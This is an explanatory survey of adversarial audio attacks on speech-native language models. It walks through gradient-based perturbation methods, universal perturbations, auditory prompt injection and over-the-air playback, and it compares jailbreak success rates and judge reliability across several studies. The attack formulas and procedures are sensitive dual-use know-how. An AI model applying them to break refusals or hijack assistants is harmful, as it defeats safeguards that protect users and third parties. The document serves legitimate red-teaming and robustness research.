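# Adversarial audio perturbations against speech-native language models

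## How language models take in speech, and what an adversarial perturbation is

An audio-language model is a language model that takes in encoded sound directly, rather than only a written transcript as in earlier voice assistants. An adversarial perturbation is a change to a recording that an attacker computes to make such a model misbehave. The recording still sounds like the same speech or music to a listener, perhaps with some hiss or echo, but the model may answer a request it would normally refuse or follow an instruction that nobody spoke. Researchers first developed these perturbations against speech-recognition software, and the same mathematics applies to language models with few changes.

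### From a recording to the language model

The software receives a recording as a list of numbers, usually 16,000 per second, each giving the air pressure at one instant on a scale where full volume is 1. A four-second question is therefore 64,000 numbers. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how LFM2-Audio, a small model of about 1.5 billion parameters, processes them. The software first computes a spectrogram by measuring the energy in 128 frequency bands over 25-millisecond windows that start 10 milliseconds apart. This gives about 400 columns of 128 numbers. The audio encoder, a neural network, merges every eight columns into one and computes 512 features for each resulting 80-millisecond slice. An adapter, a much smaller network, then converts each slice's features into 2,048 numbers, the size of the vectors that represent words inside the language model. The four-second question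 becomes 50 input vectors, which the model processes the same way as text.

The length of audio that each vector covers varies between models. Qwen2-Audio, an open model that several attack studies target, produces one vector per 40 milliseconds (Chu, Xu and colleagues, *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report*, 2024), so the four-second clip becomes 100 vectors. Qwen3.5-Omni, a newer model from the same team, produces one vector per 160 milliseconds (Qwen Team, *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, 2026), so the same clip becomes 25.

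A cascaded system instead uses speech-recognition software to transcribe the words, a text-only language model to answer them, and a third program to read the answer aloud. *GLM-4-Voice* (Zeng, Du and colleagues, 2024) lists the common complaints about this arrangement: it is slow, errors accumulate between stages, and tone of voice is lost. But a perturbation can reach the language model only as words in a transcript, which a filter can check. End-to-end models have no such transcript to check. *MiniCPM-o 4.5* (2026) describes a model that is differentiable from the encoders to the generator of speech tokens, meaning that calculus can trace how a small change at one end alters the other. The purpose is to train the parts together, but an attacker who has the weights can use the same method.

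End-to-end models also differ in what the language model receives. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies nine of 13 such models as continuous, three as discrete and one as hybrid. Qwen2-Audio is continuous, which means the vectors its language model receives can take any value, so a slight change in the sound slightly changes the input.

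GLM-4-Voice is discrete. Its audio tokenizer replaces each feature vector with the nearest entry of a fixed codebook, and the language model gets only the entry's number. Zeng and colleagues' tokenizer emits 12.5 tokens and 175 bits a second, which works out at 14 bits per token, or one choice among 16,384. Four seconds of speech shrink to 700 bits, from about a million in a 16-bit recording. (Picking the nearest entry also interrupts the gradient, an obstacle that attackers have found ways around.)

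Kimi-Audio, the hybrid, takes discrete tokens from the GLM-4-Voice tokenizer and adds to each one a continuous vector from an encoder of Whisper, a widely used family of speech-recognition networks (*Kimi-Audio Technical Report*, 2025). An adaptor first reduces the Whisper features from 50 a second to 12.5 to match the token rate.

End-to-end models may differ less from cascades than diagrams of the two suggest. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, compared end-to-end models with cascades built on the same underlying language model. On a news-classification task, Ultravox agreed with its matched cascade almost perfectly (0.93 on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance). When both were wrong, they picked the same wrong label 96% of the time. Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its cascade, scoring between 0.54 and 0.85 on tasks that can be solved from a transcript alone.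 So some end-to-end models seem to transcribe internally and then reason over the words. But Billa used clean speech and speech with background babble, and two systems that agree on ordinary recordings can still react differently to a recording optimized against one of them.

Some evidence suggests that cascaded and end-to-end systems respond differently to attack. *AUDIOJAILBREAK* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested well-known text jailbreaks by having a speech synthesizer read them aloud and a classifier judge whether the answers were harmful. The jailbreaks that still made sense as sentences worked on a cascaded model. On end-to-end models the average success rate was 9.1%, compared with 42.7% for the text versions on text models. Part of the explanation is that the spoken prompts were often too long for the encoder, and that some text attacks depend on punctuation that no synthesizer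 can pronounce. The low rate mostly shows that reading text aloud is a poor way to attack end-to-end models, and it does not measure how well they resist changes to the waveform itself.

### The perturbation as an optimization problem

Chu and colleagues trained Qwen2-Audio by adjusting its weights, while leaving the recordings unchanged, to raise the probability of each correct next token given the encoded audio and the text so far. An attacker also works with next-token probabilities, but keeps the weights fixed and changes the recording.

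Write x for the original recording, δ (delta) for the perturbation, c for any instruction that comes with the audio, and y for the target text, a sequence of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. The attacker looks for the δ that solves

minimize L(δ) = − Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, c, x + δ)

subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every sample i, with x + δ still a valid recording.

L is the cross-entropy loss. It is large when the model assigns the target text a low probability and falls towards zero as that probability approaches 1. For a ten-token target, a probability of 0.001 at every token gives a loss of about 69, and a probability of 0.9 gives about 1. The bound ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, the most that any one sample may change.

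The standard way to solve this is projected gradient descent. One step reads

δ⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π( δ⁽ᵏ⁾ − α · sign(∇L(δ⁽ᵏ⁾)) )

Here k counts the steps and δ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the perturbation so far. The gradient ∇L has one entry per audio sample, and the sign of each entry shows whether raising that sample would raise or lower the loss. The sign function keeps only this direction, as +1 or −1. Every sample then moves by the step size α (alpha). The formula has a minus sign because the attacker wants to lower the loss on a chosen text. Textbook versions, such as the one in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), have a plus sign because they push an image classifier away from the right answer. The projection Π brings any change that exceeds the budget back to the limit. As *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) explains, the projection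 can also enforce other conditions for a valid input. For audio, this means keeping every sample between −1 and 1.

For the four-second clip, with ε = 0.01, α = 0.001 and no initial perturbation, the first step moves nearly all of the 64,000 samples by 0.001, each up or down according to the sign of its gradient. A sample whose gradient keeps pointing the same way reaches the limit of 0.01 after ten steps and stays there, while others move back and forth as their gradients change sign. No single sample matters much, because the effect comes from tens of thousands of small changes that all favour the target text.

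The loudness of the change is usually measured by the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the power of the recording divided by the power of the change, expressed in decibels. Power is the mean of the squared samples, and its square root is the RMS (root mean square) amplitude. If the speech has an RMS amplitude of 0.1 and the change has one of 0.01, their powers are 0.01 and 0.0001. The ratio is 100, and 10 · log₁₀(100) gives 20 dB. With a budget of 0.01, the signal-to-noise ratio for this clip is always at least 20 dB, because the RMS amplitude of the change cannot exceed the magnitude of its largest sample.

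A perturbation 20 dB below the speech can still be audible. That figure is an average over the clip, so a steady hiss hidden by a loud vowel can be obvious in the pause after it. Some attacks use far smaller changes. *Never Stop Speaking* (Cheng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) limits the change in each sample to 0.0001, about three times the smallest step a 16-bit audio file can store, and runs 200 optimization steps per recording. On the same speech, that limit would keep the perturbation at least 60 dB below the signal. The attack also adds the perturbation only where a detector finds a voice, so the pauses are unchanged.

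Some attacks penalize audible change instead of setting a hard limit on it. Chen, Wang and colleagues add this penalty to the loss, and the optimizer balances it against the attack objective over 2,000 steps for continuous models and 3,000 for discrete ones. Their method filters the carrier, the ordinary recording that holds the perturbation, through short echo-like kernels instead of simply adding noise, so that any audible change resembles room echo. An epsilon from one study and a signal-to-noise ratio from another are therefore hard to compare without knowing how each attack altered the audio.

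### Who the attacker is

In the simplest threat model, the user is the attacker. After the model refuses a request, the user edits their own recording until the model complies. Chen, Song and colleagues call this attacker the strong adversary, because the attacker knows every word of the prompt and can compute a new perturbation for each prompt. No other person has to be fooled, so stealth hardly matters except for evading automatic filters.

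In auditory prompt injection, the user is the victim. The attacker controls a piece of audio that the user will give to the model (such as a video clip, a song, or one participant's voice in a recorded meeting) but doesn't see the user's question or any accompanying text. Chen, Wang and colleagues use this setup. It makes the attack much harder because the same recording has to work whatever the user asks, and the user may well be listening to it.

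An attacker who plays sound through a nearby loudspeaker faces even harder conditions, because the perturbation must still work after passing through the speaker, the room and the microphone, and the attacker controls its start time only roughly. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) describes an attacker who plays sound near an innocent person's phone so that the voice assistant wakes and carries out a command. To simulate this, the researchers played optimized audio from a laptop, recorded it on a separate phone and fed the recording to Qwen2-Audio. The weak adversary of Chen, Song and colleagues can operate in the same way, playing a sound just after the user finishes speaking, without knowing beforehand what the user will say or for how long.

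The gradient step above requires access to the model's weights, which is called the white-box setting. When the target is a black box, such as a commercial service, the attacker usually computes the perturbation on a surrogate, a similar model whose weights are public, and hopes that it transfers to the target. Chen, Wang and colleagues defend their white-box assumption by pointing out that many providers publish their models' weights or release close relatives of their commercial models. This argument is fair for those providers but weak for companies that release neither.

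A successful white-box attack proves that a suitable perturbation exists within the budget. A failed attack is weaker evidence that none exists, because the optimizer may have stopped at a poor solution.

### From speech recognition to open-ended answers

This line of work goes back to *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), in which Carlini and Wagner attacked Mozilla's open-source implementation of DeepSpeech, a speech-recognition network. They took 100 recordings from a public speech collection and randomly chose ten incorrect target sentences for each. For each target, they searched for a quiet change to the recording that would make the network transcribe it as that sentence. They counted an attempt as successful only if the transcript matched the target exactly, and every attempt succeeded. Each attempt took about an hour on one graphics card.

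Carlini and Wagner measured the loudness of a perturbation by comparing its largest sample with the largest sample of the recording. Their perturbations averaged −31 dB, which means a peak about one thirty-fifth as high as the speech's. This measure differs from the signal-to-noise ratio. If the clip from the worked example peaks at 0.5, its perturbation is at −34 dB by their measure, while the signal-to-noise ratio is still 20 dB.

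In their side experiments, a single large step along the sign of the gradient, the attack that needs the least computation, could garble a transcript but couldn't produce a chosen one. The loss fell at first and then levelled off. Many small steps were necessary, which is why later attacks run for hundreds or thousands of them. Making the network output nothing was easier than making it output a particular phrase. Starting from classical music instead of speech was harder and needed a louder change, −20 dB on average. With extra work, they could make the perturbation survive MP3 compression, but this made it about 15 dB louder.

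The attack stopped working when a loudspeaker played the recordings and a microphone picked them up, so Carlini and Wagner concluded that it posed a limited threat in practice. They expected others to solve this problem, and they left open whether one perturbation could work on many recordings or transfer to other models.

An attack on a model that writes open-ended text uses nearly the same optimization as an attack on a speech recognizer, but the target is no longer the whole output. A recognizer produces one output per recording, and Carlini and Wagner specified all of it. Chen, Song and colleagues specify only an opening, a few words of agreement, and rely on the model to continue complying. A model can produce those words and then return to a refusal, which is one reason they consider the task harder than fooling a recognizer. Chen, Wang and colleagues therefore report two rates, one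 for how often the target words appear and one for how often the intended behaviour follows. The two rates can differ. After stating a planted falsehood, a couple of their models were more likely than the others to correct it in the next sentence.

The output also depends on the written question that accompanies the audio and on the earlier conversation. Either could be anything, so c in the formula is unknown, and P describes a random draw because most systems choose their words with some randomness. An attacker therefore has to lower the loss on average over many plausible contexts. A perturbation tuned to one question may have no effect with another.

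Attacks on audio-language models can have more goals than attacks on speech recognizers. An attack on a recognizer can only produce a false transcript, even if it dictates the whole sentence, whereas some audio-language models can search the web or send email. Some goals don't involve a target text. Cheng and colleagues try to make the model keep generating, to waste the operator's computing time. Their loss suppresses the special token that ends an answer. It also estimates the answer's length from the probability of stopping at each step, so that gradient descent can increase the estimated length. They counted an attack as successful when the output reached a cap of 1,024 tokens. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the LFM2 family, 87% of recordings reached the cap, and the average answer grew from 198 tokens to 942. With random noise in place of the computed perturbation, the average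 was about 206.

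## Controlled tests of breaking refusals with optimized audio

The most direct way to test whether optimized audio can break a refusal is to use the conditions most favorable to the attacker. Researchers use the model's weights to compute a perturbation for a recording of one specific request that the model refuses. If the model refuses the original recording and answers the changed one, the perturbation caused the difference. Studies differ in the text they optimize toward and in how they decide whether an answer counts as a success. Two studies disagree about which of the same two models is weaker because they count successes differently.

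### Early results on purpose-built models

In *SpeechGuard*, Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024) at Amazon reported what they believed was the first study of this problem. They built their own models by attaching a speech encoder to one of two open language models, Flan-T5 (3 billion parameters) or Mistral (7 billion). Fifteen people read 180 harmful questions aloud, giving 360 recordings at two sampling rates. For each recording, the attack optimized a perturbation to make the model give a short agreement that restated the question, an idea taken from attacks on text models.

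Peri and colleagues moved every audio sample by 0.00001 at each gradient step, for at most 100 steps, so no sample could change by more than 0.001 even though they set no perturbation budget. Across four models, the attack succeeded on 93% to 97% of the recordings each model had originally handled safely, at an average signal-to-noise ratio of 62 to 68 dB. An attack counted as successful only if another language model, Claude 2.1, classified the answer as both unsafe and relevant to the question. Random noise at 30 or 60 dB succeeded on fewer than 8% of recordings, even with three tries at each level, so disturbing the encoder was not enough by itself.

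These refusals were probably easy to break, though. Neither language model came with safety training, so the team added it, mainly with synthetic speech. On the Mistral-based models, 80% of the successful attacks needed fewer than 20 steps. The search also stopped at the first unsafe and relevant answer, so each recording had up to 100 chances to produce one, compared with three for random noise.

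### Eight public models

In AUDIOJAILBREAK, Chen, Song and colleagues ran a similar attack on eight public models. All eight were continuous, because the attack needs an exact gradient. (AdvWave, an earlier attack, handles discrete models with a second optimization phase.) They used a speech synthesizer to read 50 requests from AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful instructions, each paired with the opening of a reply that agrees to help. That opening served as the target text. The optimizer ran for 500 steps, which took 154 seconds on average. The perturbation budget was the full range of the audio scale, so the attack had no real limit on loudness.

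Chen, Song and colleagues judged the answers with a classifier from HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark. Its instructions exclude vague or very short answers, so a reply that only agrees to help should not count. Some of the models choose their words partly at random, so the researchers played each recording ten times. They reported the share of all trials that succeeded and the share of requests that succeeded at least once in ten trials. They later repeated the experiment with all 520 requests.

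| Model | 50 requests: share of trials | 50 requests: at least once in ten | 520 requests: share of trials | 520 requests: at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN | 100% | 100% | 88.5% | 90.6% |
| LLaSM | 85.8% | 97.7% | 87.4% | 97.0% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 83.6% | 90.0% | 86.7% | 94.0% |
| Qwen-Audio | 82.5% | 87.5% | 72.7% | 93.9% |
| BLSP | 69.2% | 69.2% | 85.6% | 85.6% |
| LLaMA-Omni | 53.6% | 53.6% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
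| Mini-Omni2 | 48.7% | 78.3% | 42.3% | 72.3% |
| Mini-Omni | 40.3% | 70.0% | 42.1% | 76.7% |

With ten tries per request, the attack succeeded on between 53.6% (LLaMA-Omni) and 100% (SALMONN) of the 50 requests. The two Mini-Omni models resist the attack better than LLaMA-Omni in single trials, but worse when the attacker can repeat the recording. LLaMA-Omni's rate is 53.6% in both cases.

Chen, Song and colleagues think the gap between SALMONN and LLaMA-Omni probably comes from the language models behind the encoders. The language model produces the refusals, and its developers have often trained it to refuse harmful text before anyone attaches an encoder. Thorough refusal training makes the model very unlikely to begin its response by agreeing, so the perturbation has to raise that probability further. LLaMA-Omni uses a Llama model, which Chen, Song and colleagues describe as having a very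 strict safety mechanism.

The eight models also differ in their encoders, adapters and speech training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the language model. Peri and colleagues came closer because their models shared one encoder. In their tests, 80% of the successful attacks took fewer than 20 steps on Mistral, but up to 40 on the Flan-T5 versions.

SALMONN's perfect score is also weaker evidence than it looks. Chen, Song and colleagues excluded every request that a model answered without an attack, so the percentages are based on very different numbers of requests. When they tried perturbations from other models on SALMONN, the success rate was always a multiple of one third, which suggests that only three of the 50 requests remained. SALMONN seems to top the table partly because it refused so few requests without an attack. By the same arithmetic, LLaMA-Omni's 53.6% is 15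 out of 28 requests. Qwen2-Audio's 90% is more impressive because its figures fit all 50 requests, meaning that it refused every one without an attack and answered 45 under attack.

The recording doesn't have to contain the request. In the run with all 520 requests, Chen, Song and colleagues replaced the spoken request with music, and the attack on Qwen2-Audio still succeeded in 86.9% of trials. The rate was 86.8% with sound effects and 80.7% with unrelated harmless speech. In these cases, the topic comes from the target text. The perturbation makes the model likely to begin with a sentence that agrees and names the subject, and the model then continues from there.

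### A text control and a reversed ranking

A high attack success rate means little if the model would have answered without the attack. *SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) checked for this in several ways. The team, mostly at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, tested Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni, which both use a Whisper encoder, on 246 AdvBench questions in eight categories, read by three synthetic voices.

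The controls were the written questions, given to the underlying language models, and the unaltered speech, given to the audio models. Neither produced any successes, nor did random noise of up to about 0.1 per sample, twice the attack's budget. The optimized perturbations, with a budget of 0.05 and up to 1,000 steps, succeeded on 76% to 82% of questions for Qwen2-Audio and 89% to 93% for LLaMA-Omni, depending on the voice. The written control matters most because it shows that the language models refused the same questions in text form.

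Reaching an 80% success rate took 600 to 800 steps on Qwen2-Audio and 400 to 700 on LLaMA-Omni. Peri and colleagues had needed only a few dozen steps, each a hundredth of the size. This difference is consistent with the suspicion that their purpose-built models had only light refusal training, though other differences between the studies could contribute.

AUDIOJAILBREAK ranked the two models the other way round, finding LLaMA-Omni much harder to break than Qwen2-Audio. A likely reason is that Djanibekov and colleagues counted any affirmative response as a success, although they saw both models sometimes start as the attacker wanted and then add a refusal. They also found LLaMA-Omni's answers generally less useful and less harmful than Qwen2-Audio's. Attacks on LLaMA-Omni may therefore often produce an affirmative opening with little useful content after it, which the HarmBench classifier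 would count as a failure.

The scoring rule may also affect the controls. The figure of 15 out of 28 in AUDIOJAILBREAK implies that LLaMA-Omni answered 22 of the 50 requests without any attack, whereas Djanibekov and colleagues recorded no successes on clean speech. The two studies used different questions and voices, but a rule that looks for an affirmative opening can also miss harmful answers that begin another way.

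### Letting the model write the target

An attack that fixes only the opening of an answer depends on the model to continue it harmfully. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (Dingeto, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) instead targets the whole harmful answer. Its attack, WhisperInject, first finds a harmful answer that the model itself would produce, then computes a perturbation that makes the model give this answer to a recording of someone asking about the weather.

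The first stage has no target text, because any sufficiently harmful answer will do. At each of up to 100 steps, the model generates six candidate answers to a perturbed spectrogram, using different ways of choosing words. GPT-4o-mini scores each one for harmfulness from 1 to 10. The attack rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and subtracts their average, so that better-than-average candidates get a positive weight and the others a negative one. It then changes the spectrogram to lower

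L = − (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ log P(yᵢ | m + δ)

where m is the spectrogram, δ the perturbation, yᵢ the i-th of N candidates and wᵢ its weight. Suppose the six scores are 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 7. The rescaled scores average 0.17, and the best candidate gets a weight of 0.5. The second best gets 0.06. The other weights are negative, and the attack multiplies them by 0.3 to keep the search stable, which leaves them between −0.02 and −0.05. The next perturbation therefore mostly makes the best answer more likely, and the following round of candidates starts from there.

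If nearly all the candidates are refusals, their scores provide little guidance for the search, so the attack optimizes toward a generic agreement until the answers start to vary. The attack stops when a candidate scores at least 9.

Dingeto and colleagues tested five models of between 2 and 7 billion parameters. The first stage found a suitable answer for an average of 86.7% of the requests in AdvBench and 67.0% of those in JailbreakBench, a second collection with more explicit requests. Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal had the lowest rates, at 75% on AdvBench and 40% on JailbreakBench. The other four models ranged from 88% to 91% on AdvBench and from 71% to 77% on JailbreakBench. The JailbreakBench figures are more reliable because they come from 100 requests, while the AdvBench figures come from only 23.

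The second stage starts from the harmless recording and optimizes the waveform for up to 1,000 steps toward the complete answer. Both stages together take 10 to 15 minutes per request. Changes to the waveform are limited to 0.2, a fifth of full volume. The weather question stays intelligible, but the limit is four times the one in *SPIRIT*.

An answer in the model's own wording should be an easier target than a text from elsewhere, because the loss is summed over every token. A 100-token answer has a loss of about 69 if each token has a probability of 0.5 given the tokens before it, and about 300 if an unfamiliar style lowers that probability to 0.05. When the target is the model's own answer, the perturbation mainly has to produce the first few tokens, after which each word makes the next one likely. For a text from elsewhere, it may have to correct the model at many points. A short target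 like the one in AUDIOJAILBREAK mostly avoids this problem, since the model writes the rest in its own words.

Dingeto and colleagues call this a hypothesis. Their main results include no matching run with imposed answers, so they don't show how much the first stage helps. The clearer benefit is that nobody has to write a target for each request.

Three automatic judges scored the complete attack. On JailbreakBench, the average success rate was 46.4% with StrongREJECT, which rates how specific and convincing an answer is. It was 59.0% with a text classifier and 74.8% with Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier. On AdvBench, the rates were 70.5%, 75.6% and 80.9%, respectively.

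The complete attack on Phi-4-Multimodal succeeded on 34% of JailbreakBench requests as judged by StrongREJECT, but 73% as judged by Llama Guard. The StrongREJECT rate is close to the 40% of requests for which the first stage found a target. The smaller Gemma 3n model also had a StrongREJECT rate of 34%, although the first stage had found targets for 75% of its requests. The main obstacle therefore seems to have been finding a harmful answer on Phi-4-Multimodal and reproducing it from the weather recording on Gemma.

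A larger perturbation budget didn't reliably make the attack more successful. On the smaller Qwen2.5-Omni model, the StrongREJECT rate on AdvBench was 87% at a budget of 0.2, 65% at 0.3 and 83% at 0.5. Every perturbation that fits the smallest budget also fits the larger ones, so a perfect optimizer could not do worse with a larger budget. The drop at 0.3 amounts to five of the 23 requests, so it probably reflects chance and imperfect searches.

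### Adding an optimized text suffix

Many audio-language models accept typed text along with sound, and an attacker can optimize both. *On Optimizing Multimodal Jailbreaks for Spoken Language Models* (Krishnan, Stańczak and Klakow, 2026) presents an attack called JAMA that does this. The attacker types a harmful request followed by a string of optimized tokens, and attaches a clip of speech or music unrelated to the request.

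Text can't change by tiny amounts, so the text and audio need different methods. For the text, JAMA uses greedy coordinate gradient, which uses the gradient to find promising replacement tokens, tries a batch of them and keeps the version with the lowest loss. Each round takes one gradient step on the audio, then replaces one token based on the loss with the changed audio.

Krishnan and colleagues tailored their attack less closely to specific requests than the other experiments did. They optimized each pair of suffix and clip on eight AdvBench requests and tested it on 480 different ones. They report that the joint attack raised success rates by a factor of 1.5 to 20 over attacks on text or audio alone, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge.

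The multiple depends heavily on the success rate before audio is added. On Qwen2-Audio, a 16-token suffix alone succeeded on 90.9% of requests, so the joint attack could raise that by at most a tenth. On Qwen2.5-Omni, a suffix of the same length reached 59%, and the best joint attack that Krishnan and colleagues analysed in detail reached 79%. Gemma 3n resisted the text attack almost completely, at 3% even with four times as many tokens, and audio alone had only a weak effect. Combining the two broke more refusals, especially with music clips of four or eight seconds, so testing Gemma against each attack separately would have missed this vulnerability.

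Audio alone was consistently weaker than text alone in these tests. That may not hold in general, because the audio budget was 0.001, a fiftieth of *SPIRIT*'s, and a single clip had to work for hundreds of unseen requests.

The text suffix lowers the loss quickly in the first few hundred steps, and the audio then lowers it more slowly. Krishnan and colleagues used this to build a version that optimizes the suffix first, without audio, and then the audio. It took between a sixth and a quarter of the original computing time, but its success rate was about 10 percentage points lower on average. The gap shrank with longer suffixes.

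### What a counted success is worth

All of these attacks use the target model's own gradients. They show that perturbations can defeat refusal training in more than a dozen open models, but their results don't establish a success rate for closed systems, where the attacker has no access to gradients.

The rates are also a weaker measure of harm than they appear. Llama Guard, which was used to judge responses for JAMA's figures and the highest WhisperInject averages, seems to overstate attackers' success. When Chen, Song and colleagues tested it as a defence, it flagged about 76% of the harmless responses to their basic attack as unsafe, including some that only agreed and repeated the request. The StrongREJECT rates are stricter, but Dingeto and colleagues counted any score of at least 0.25 out of 1 as a success, so an answer only needs to be a quarter of the way up the scale for both specificity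 and persuasiveness.

Looser rules for judging success can count stranger answers as jailbreaks. Djanibekov and colleagues print a jailbroken answer in which Qwen2-Audio responds to a request for a book promoting illegal drugs. The model agreed, then summarized *The Great Gatsby* and warned about substance abuse. The researchers also reviewed the jailbreak results they had prepared for release and found no practical instructions in them.

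## Controlled tests of one recording that works for many requests

An attacker can compute a universal perturbation once and reuse it, instead of running the optimization again for each request. Papers use the word "universal" for at least four claims: that the perturbation works on new requests, with new carriers, for kinds of harm it wasn't trained on, or on new models. Researchers have shown that perturbations work on new requests for eleven open models, with success rates as low as 30% on some. For breaking refusals, the evidence on new carriers and new kinds of harm comes mostly from one model, SALMONN. The universal runs described here don't test whether a perturbation works on new models, because the researchers computed a different one for each model. In separate transfer tests of AUDIOJAILBREAK, Chen, Song and colleagues found that some perturbations also worked on other models,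 though with limited success on some of them.

### How one perturbation comes to cover many requests

The usual method is to average the loss over several requests. In AUDIOJAILBREAK, Chen, Song and colleagues take K recorded requests x₁ … x_K, each with its own agreeing opening yᵢ, and solve

minimize (1/K) Σᵢ − log P(yᵢ | xᵢ + δ)

subject to |δⱼ| ≤ ε for every sample j.

A change to the audio now helps only if it lowers the average loss. A change that lowers the loss by 10 for one request but raises it by 2 for each of nine others increases the average by 0.8, so the optimizer avoids it. Chen, Song and colleagues set K to 10, drew the requests at random at each step, and ran 10,000 steps, compared with 500 for a single request.

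Their single-request attack had no real limit on loudness, but this one needs a limit because a loud perturbation would drown out the request, and the model could no longer match each recording to its opening. They therefore kept every sample of the perturbation within ±0.02.

An attacker who can only play a sound after the user stops speaking averages over ordinary user questions u₁ … u_K instead. With ∥ for joining two recordings end to end, the objective is

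minimize (1/K) Σᵢ − log P(y | uᵢ ∥ (x + δ)).

The target y is now the same for every question, and K is 5. A random gap of up to 100 milliseconds before the clip makes its timing less critical.

Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025), in *I am bad*, averaged over carriers. They placed a short prefix p before n different recordings and solved

minimize (1/n) Σᵢ L(p ∥ xᵢ), where L(x) = − Σⱼ log P(tⱼ | x).

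The text prompt in this loss is empty, so the perturbation can't be tailored to the wording of any request. The targets t₁, t₂ and so on are sentences from a corpus of 66 derogatory statements about one demographic group, one gender and humanity in general. The researchers took the corpus from an earlier attack on models that take images as input. Each round of optimization uses eight of these statements. The perturbation can only make hateful text more likely in general, and the researchers have to test afterwards whether this also weakens refusals.

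### New requests

A perturbation must be trained on several requests to work on new ones. When Chen, Song and colleagues trained one on a single prompt, it almost never worked on new prompts. Training on five prompts restored its success.

Their headline figures need some care. The introduction of the paper gives minimum success rates for universal attacks of 87% when the attacker edits the request itself and 76% when the attacker only adds a clip after the user's question. (In the second case, success means forcing a chosen sentence, not obtaining harmful content.) The results section gives a minimum of 73%, which covers only Qwen-Audio. None of these is a minimum across all the models they tested. When they ran the first kind of attack on eight models, four of them had rates below 70%, even with ten tries per request:

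| Model | One perturbation for all requests: share of trials | One perturbation for all requests: at least once in ten | One perturbation per request: at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen-Audio | 90.0% | 100% | 87.5% |
| Mini-Omni | 35.3% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Mini-Omni2 | 50.9% | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| LLaSM | 44.0% | 69.2% | 97.7% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 32.0% | 42.0% | 90.0% |
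| LLaMA-Omni | 37.1% | 37.1% | 53.6% |
| BLSP | 30.0% | 30.0% | 69.2% |

Qwen2-Audio shows the largest drop, from 90% to 42%. Part of the drop may come from the budget of 0.02, since the single-request attack could use the full audio scale. The two sets of results also seem to come from different requests. LLaMA-Omni's single-request rate implied 28 requests, but no whole number out of 28 gives 37.1%.

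On Qwen-Audio, the universal perturbation did better than the tailored ones. Chen, Song and colleagues suggest that a perturbation tuned to one request can overfit to the model's random word choices during optimization, while training on many requests evens these out. That is plausible, but the universal attack also ran for twenty times as many steps, which may explain the difference. The tailored attack's figures on this model are also consistent with a test of as few as eight requests, seven of them successful, in which case the gap would be a single request.

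In *GRM*, Wang, Na and colleagues (2026) report higher success rates on newer models. They trained one perturbation per model on 80% of the 520 AdvBench requests and tested it on the remaining 104. The success rate averaged 88.46% across Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni, LLaMA-Omni2 and MERaLiON-2, which means each model's rate was at least about 53%. These rates aren't directly comparable with those in the table because the judge was Llama Guard 3, which flagged many harmless answers in AUDIOJAILBREAK's tests.

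Wang, Na and colleagues assume that the attacker leaves the perturbation on for all the audio the model receives, so it must not disrupt ordinary use, or somebody will notice. To choose where to put the perturbation, they compute two gradients for each frequency band of the spectrogram. The first measures how strongly the band affects the attack loss, and the second measures how strongly it affects Whisper's ability to transcribe the speech. They divide the first by the second and keep only the highest-scoring bands. A second term in the loss penalizes changes in the encoder's overall summary of the recording, to preserve the meaning of the user's request.

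Restricting the perturbation to fewer frequency bands reduced attack success less than one might expect. Covering more bands increased transcription errors but didn't steadily raise attack success. The main limitation is that the perturbation changes the spectrogram and not the sound. The 88% figure therefore applies to an attacker who can alter the spectrogram inside the software. An attacker with only a loudspeaker or an audio file would still have to find a waveform with the same effect.

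The JAMA experiments were a harder test of generalization because they used only eight training requests. With audio alone, success depended on the starting clip. Music worked best, and longer clips worked better than shorter ones. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that music gives the attack a wider range of frequencies to use, and that the words in a speech clip can make the model less likely to comply.

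### New carriers and new kinds of harm

Gupta and colleagues ran the broadest test of what else a perturbation can generalize to, but they used only one model, the 7-billion-parameter version of SALMONN. Its language model is Vicuna, a chatbot trained on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT. The researchers started from five recordings in SALMONN's code repository: a boy asking about the highest mountain, the opening of a song, a man talking over gunshots, a man talking about duck calls and a one-second shout. In each of 178 experiments, they optimized a recording and then tested it.

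The researchers assembled 140 typed prompts that the model refuses without an attack, 20 in each of seven categories. Three categories cover hate: against the groups named in the training sentences, against other groups, and against individuals or people in general. The other four are illegal activity, physical violence, sexual content, and a mixed group that includes misinformation and personal data. Another language model, Mixtral, labelled each answer as toxic or refused, and the researchers also checked answers by hand.

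The highest success rate was 65% (13 of 20 prompts), for hate against the groups in the training sentences. This was the best result from many runs, and typical runs did much worse. The average success rate was 17.7% when Gupta and colleagues limited the size of the perturbation, 15.4% when they optimized only a prefix, and 14% when they confined the change to frequencies that are hard to hear. Tighter limits didn't consistently weaken the attack. On the mountain recording, a limit of 0.001 gave a success rate of 56.7%, compared with 33.3% with no limit, which suggests that the result depends a good deal on where a particular optimization run happens to end up.

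The attack also worked in categories absent from the training sentences, including violence and illegal activity, at rates Gupta and colleagues call considerable. This is surprising because nothing in the training corpus resembles instructions for a crime. However, Mixtral was instructed to count an answer as toxic if it was rude, biased, false or politically opinionated, as well as if it gave dangerous guidance, so an insult in reply to a question about a crime would count. The experiment shows that hostile or improper answers spread across topics, but it is weaker evidence that the model will help with any harmful task.

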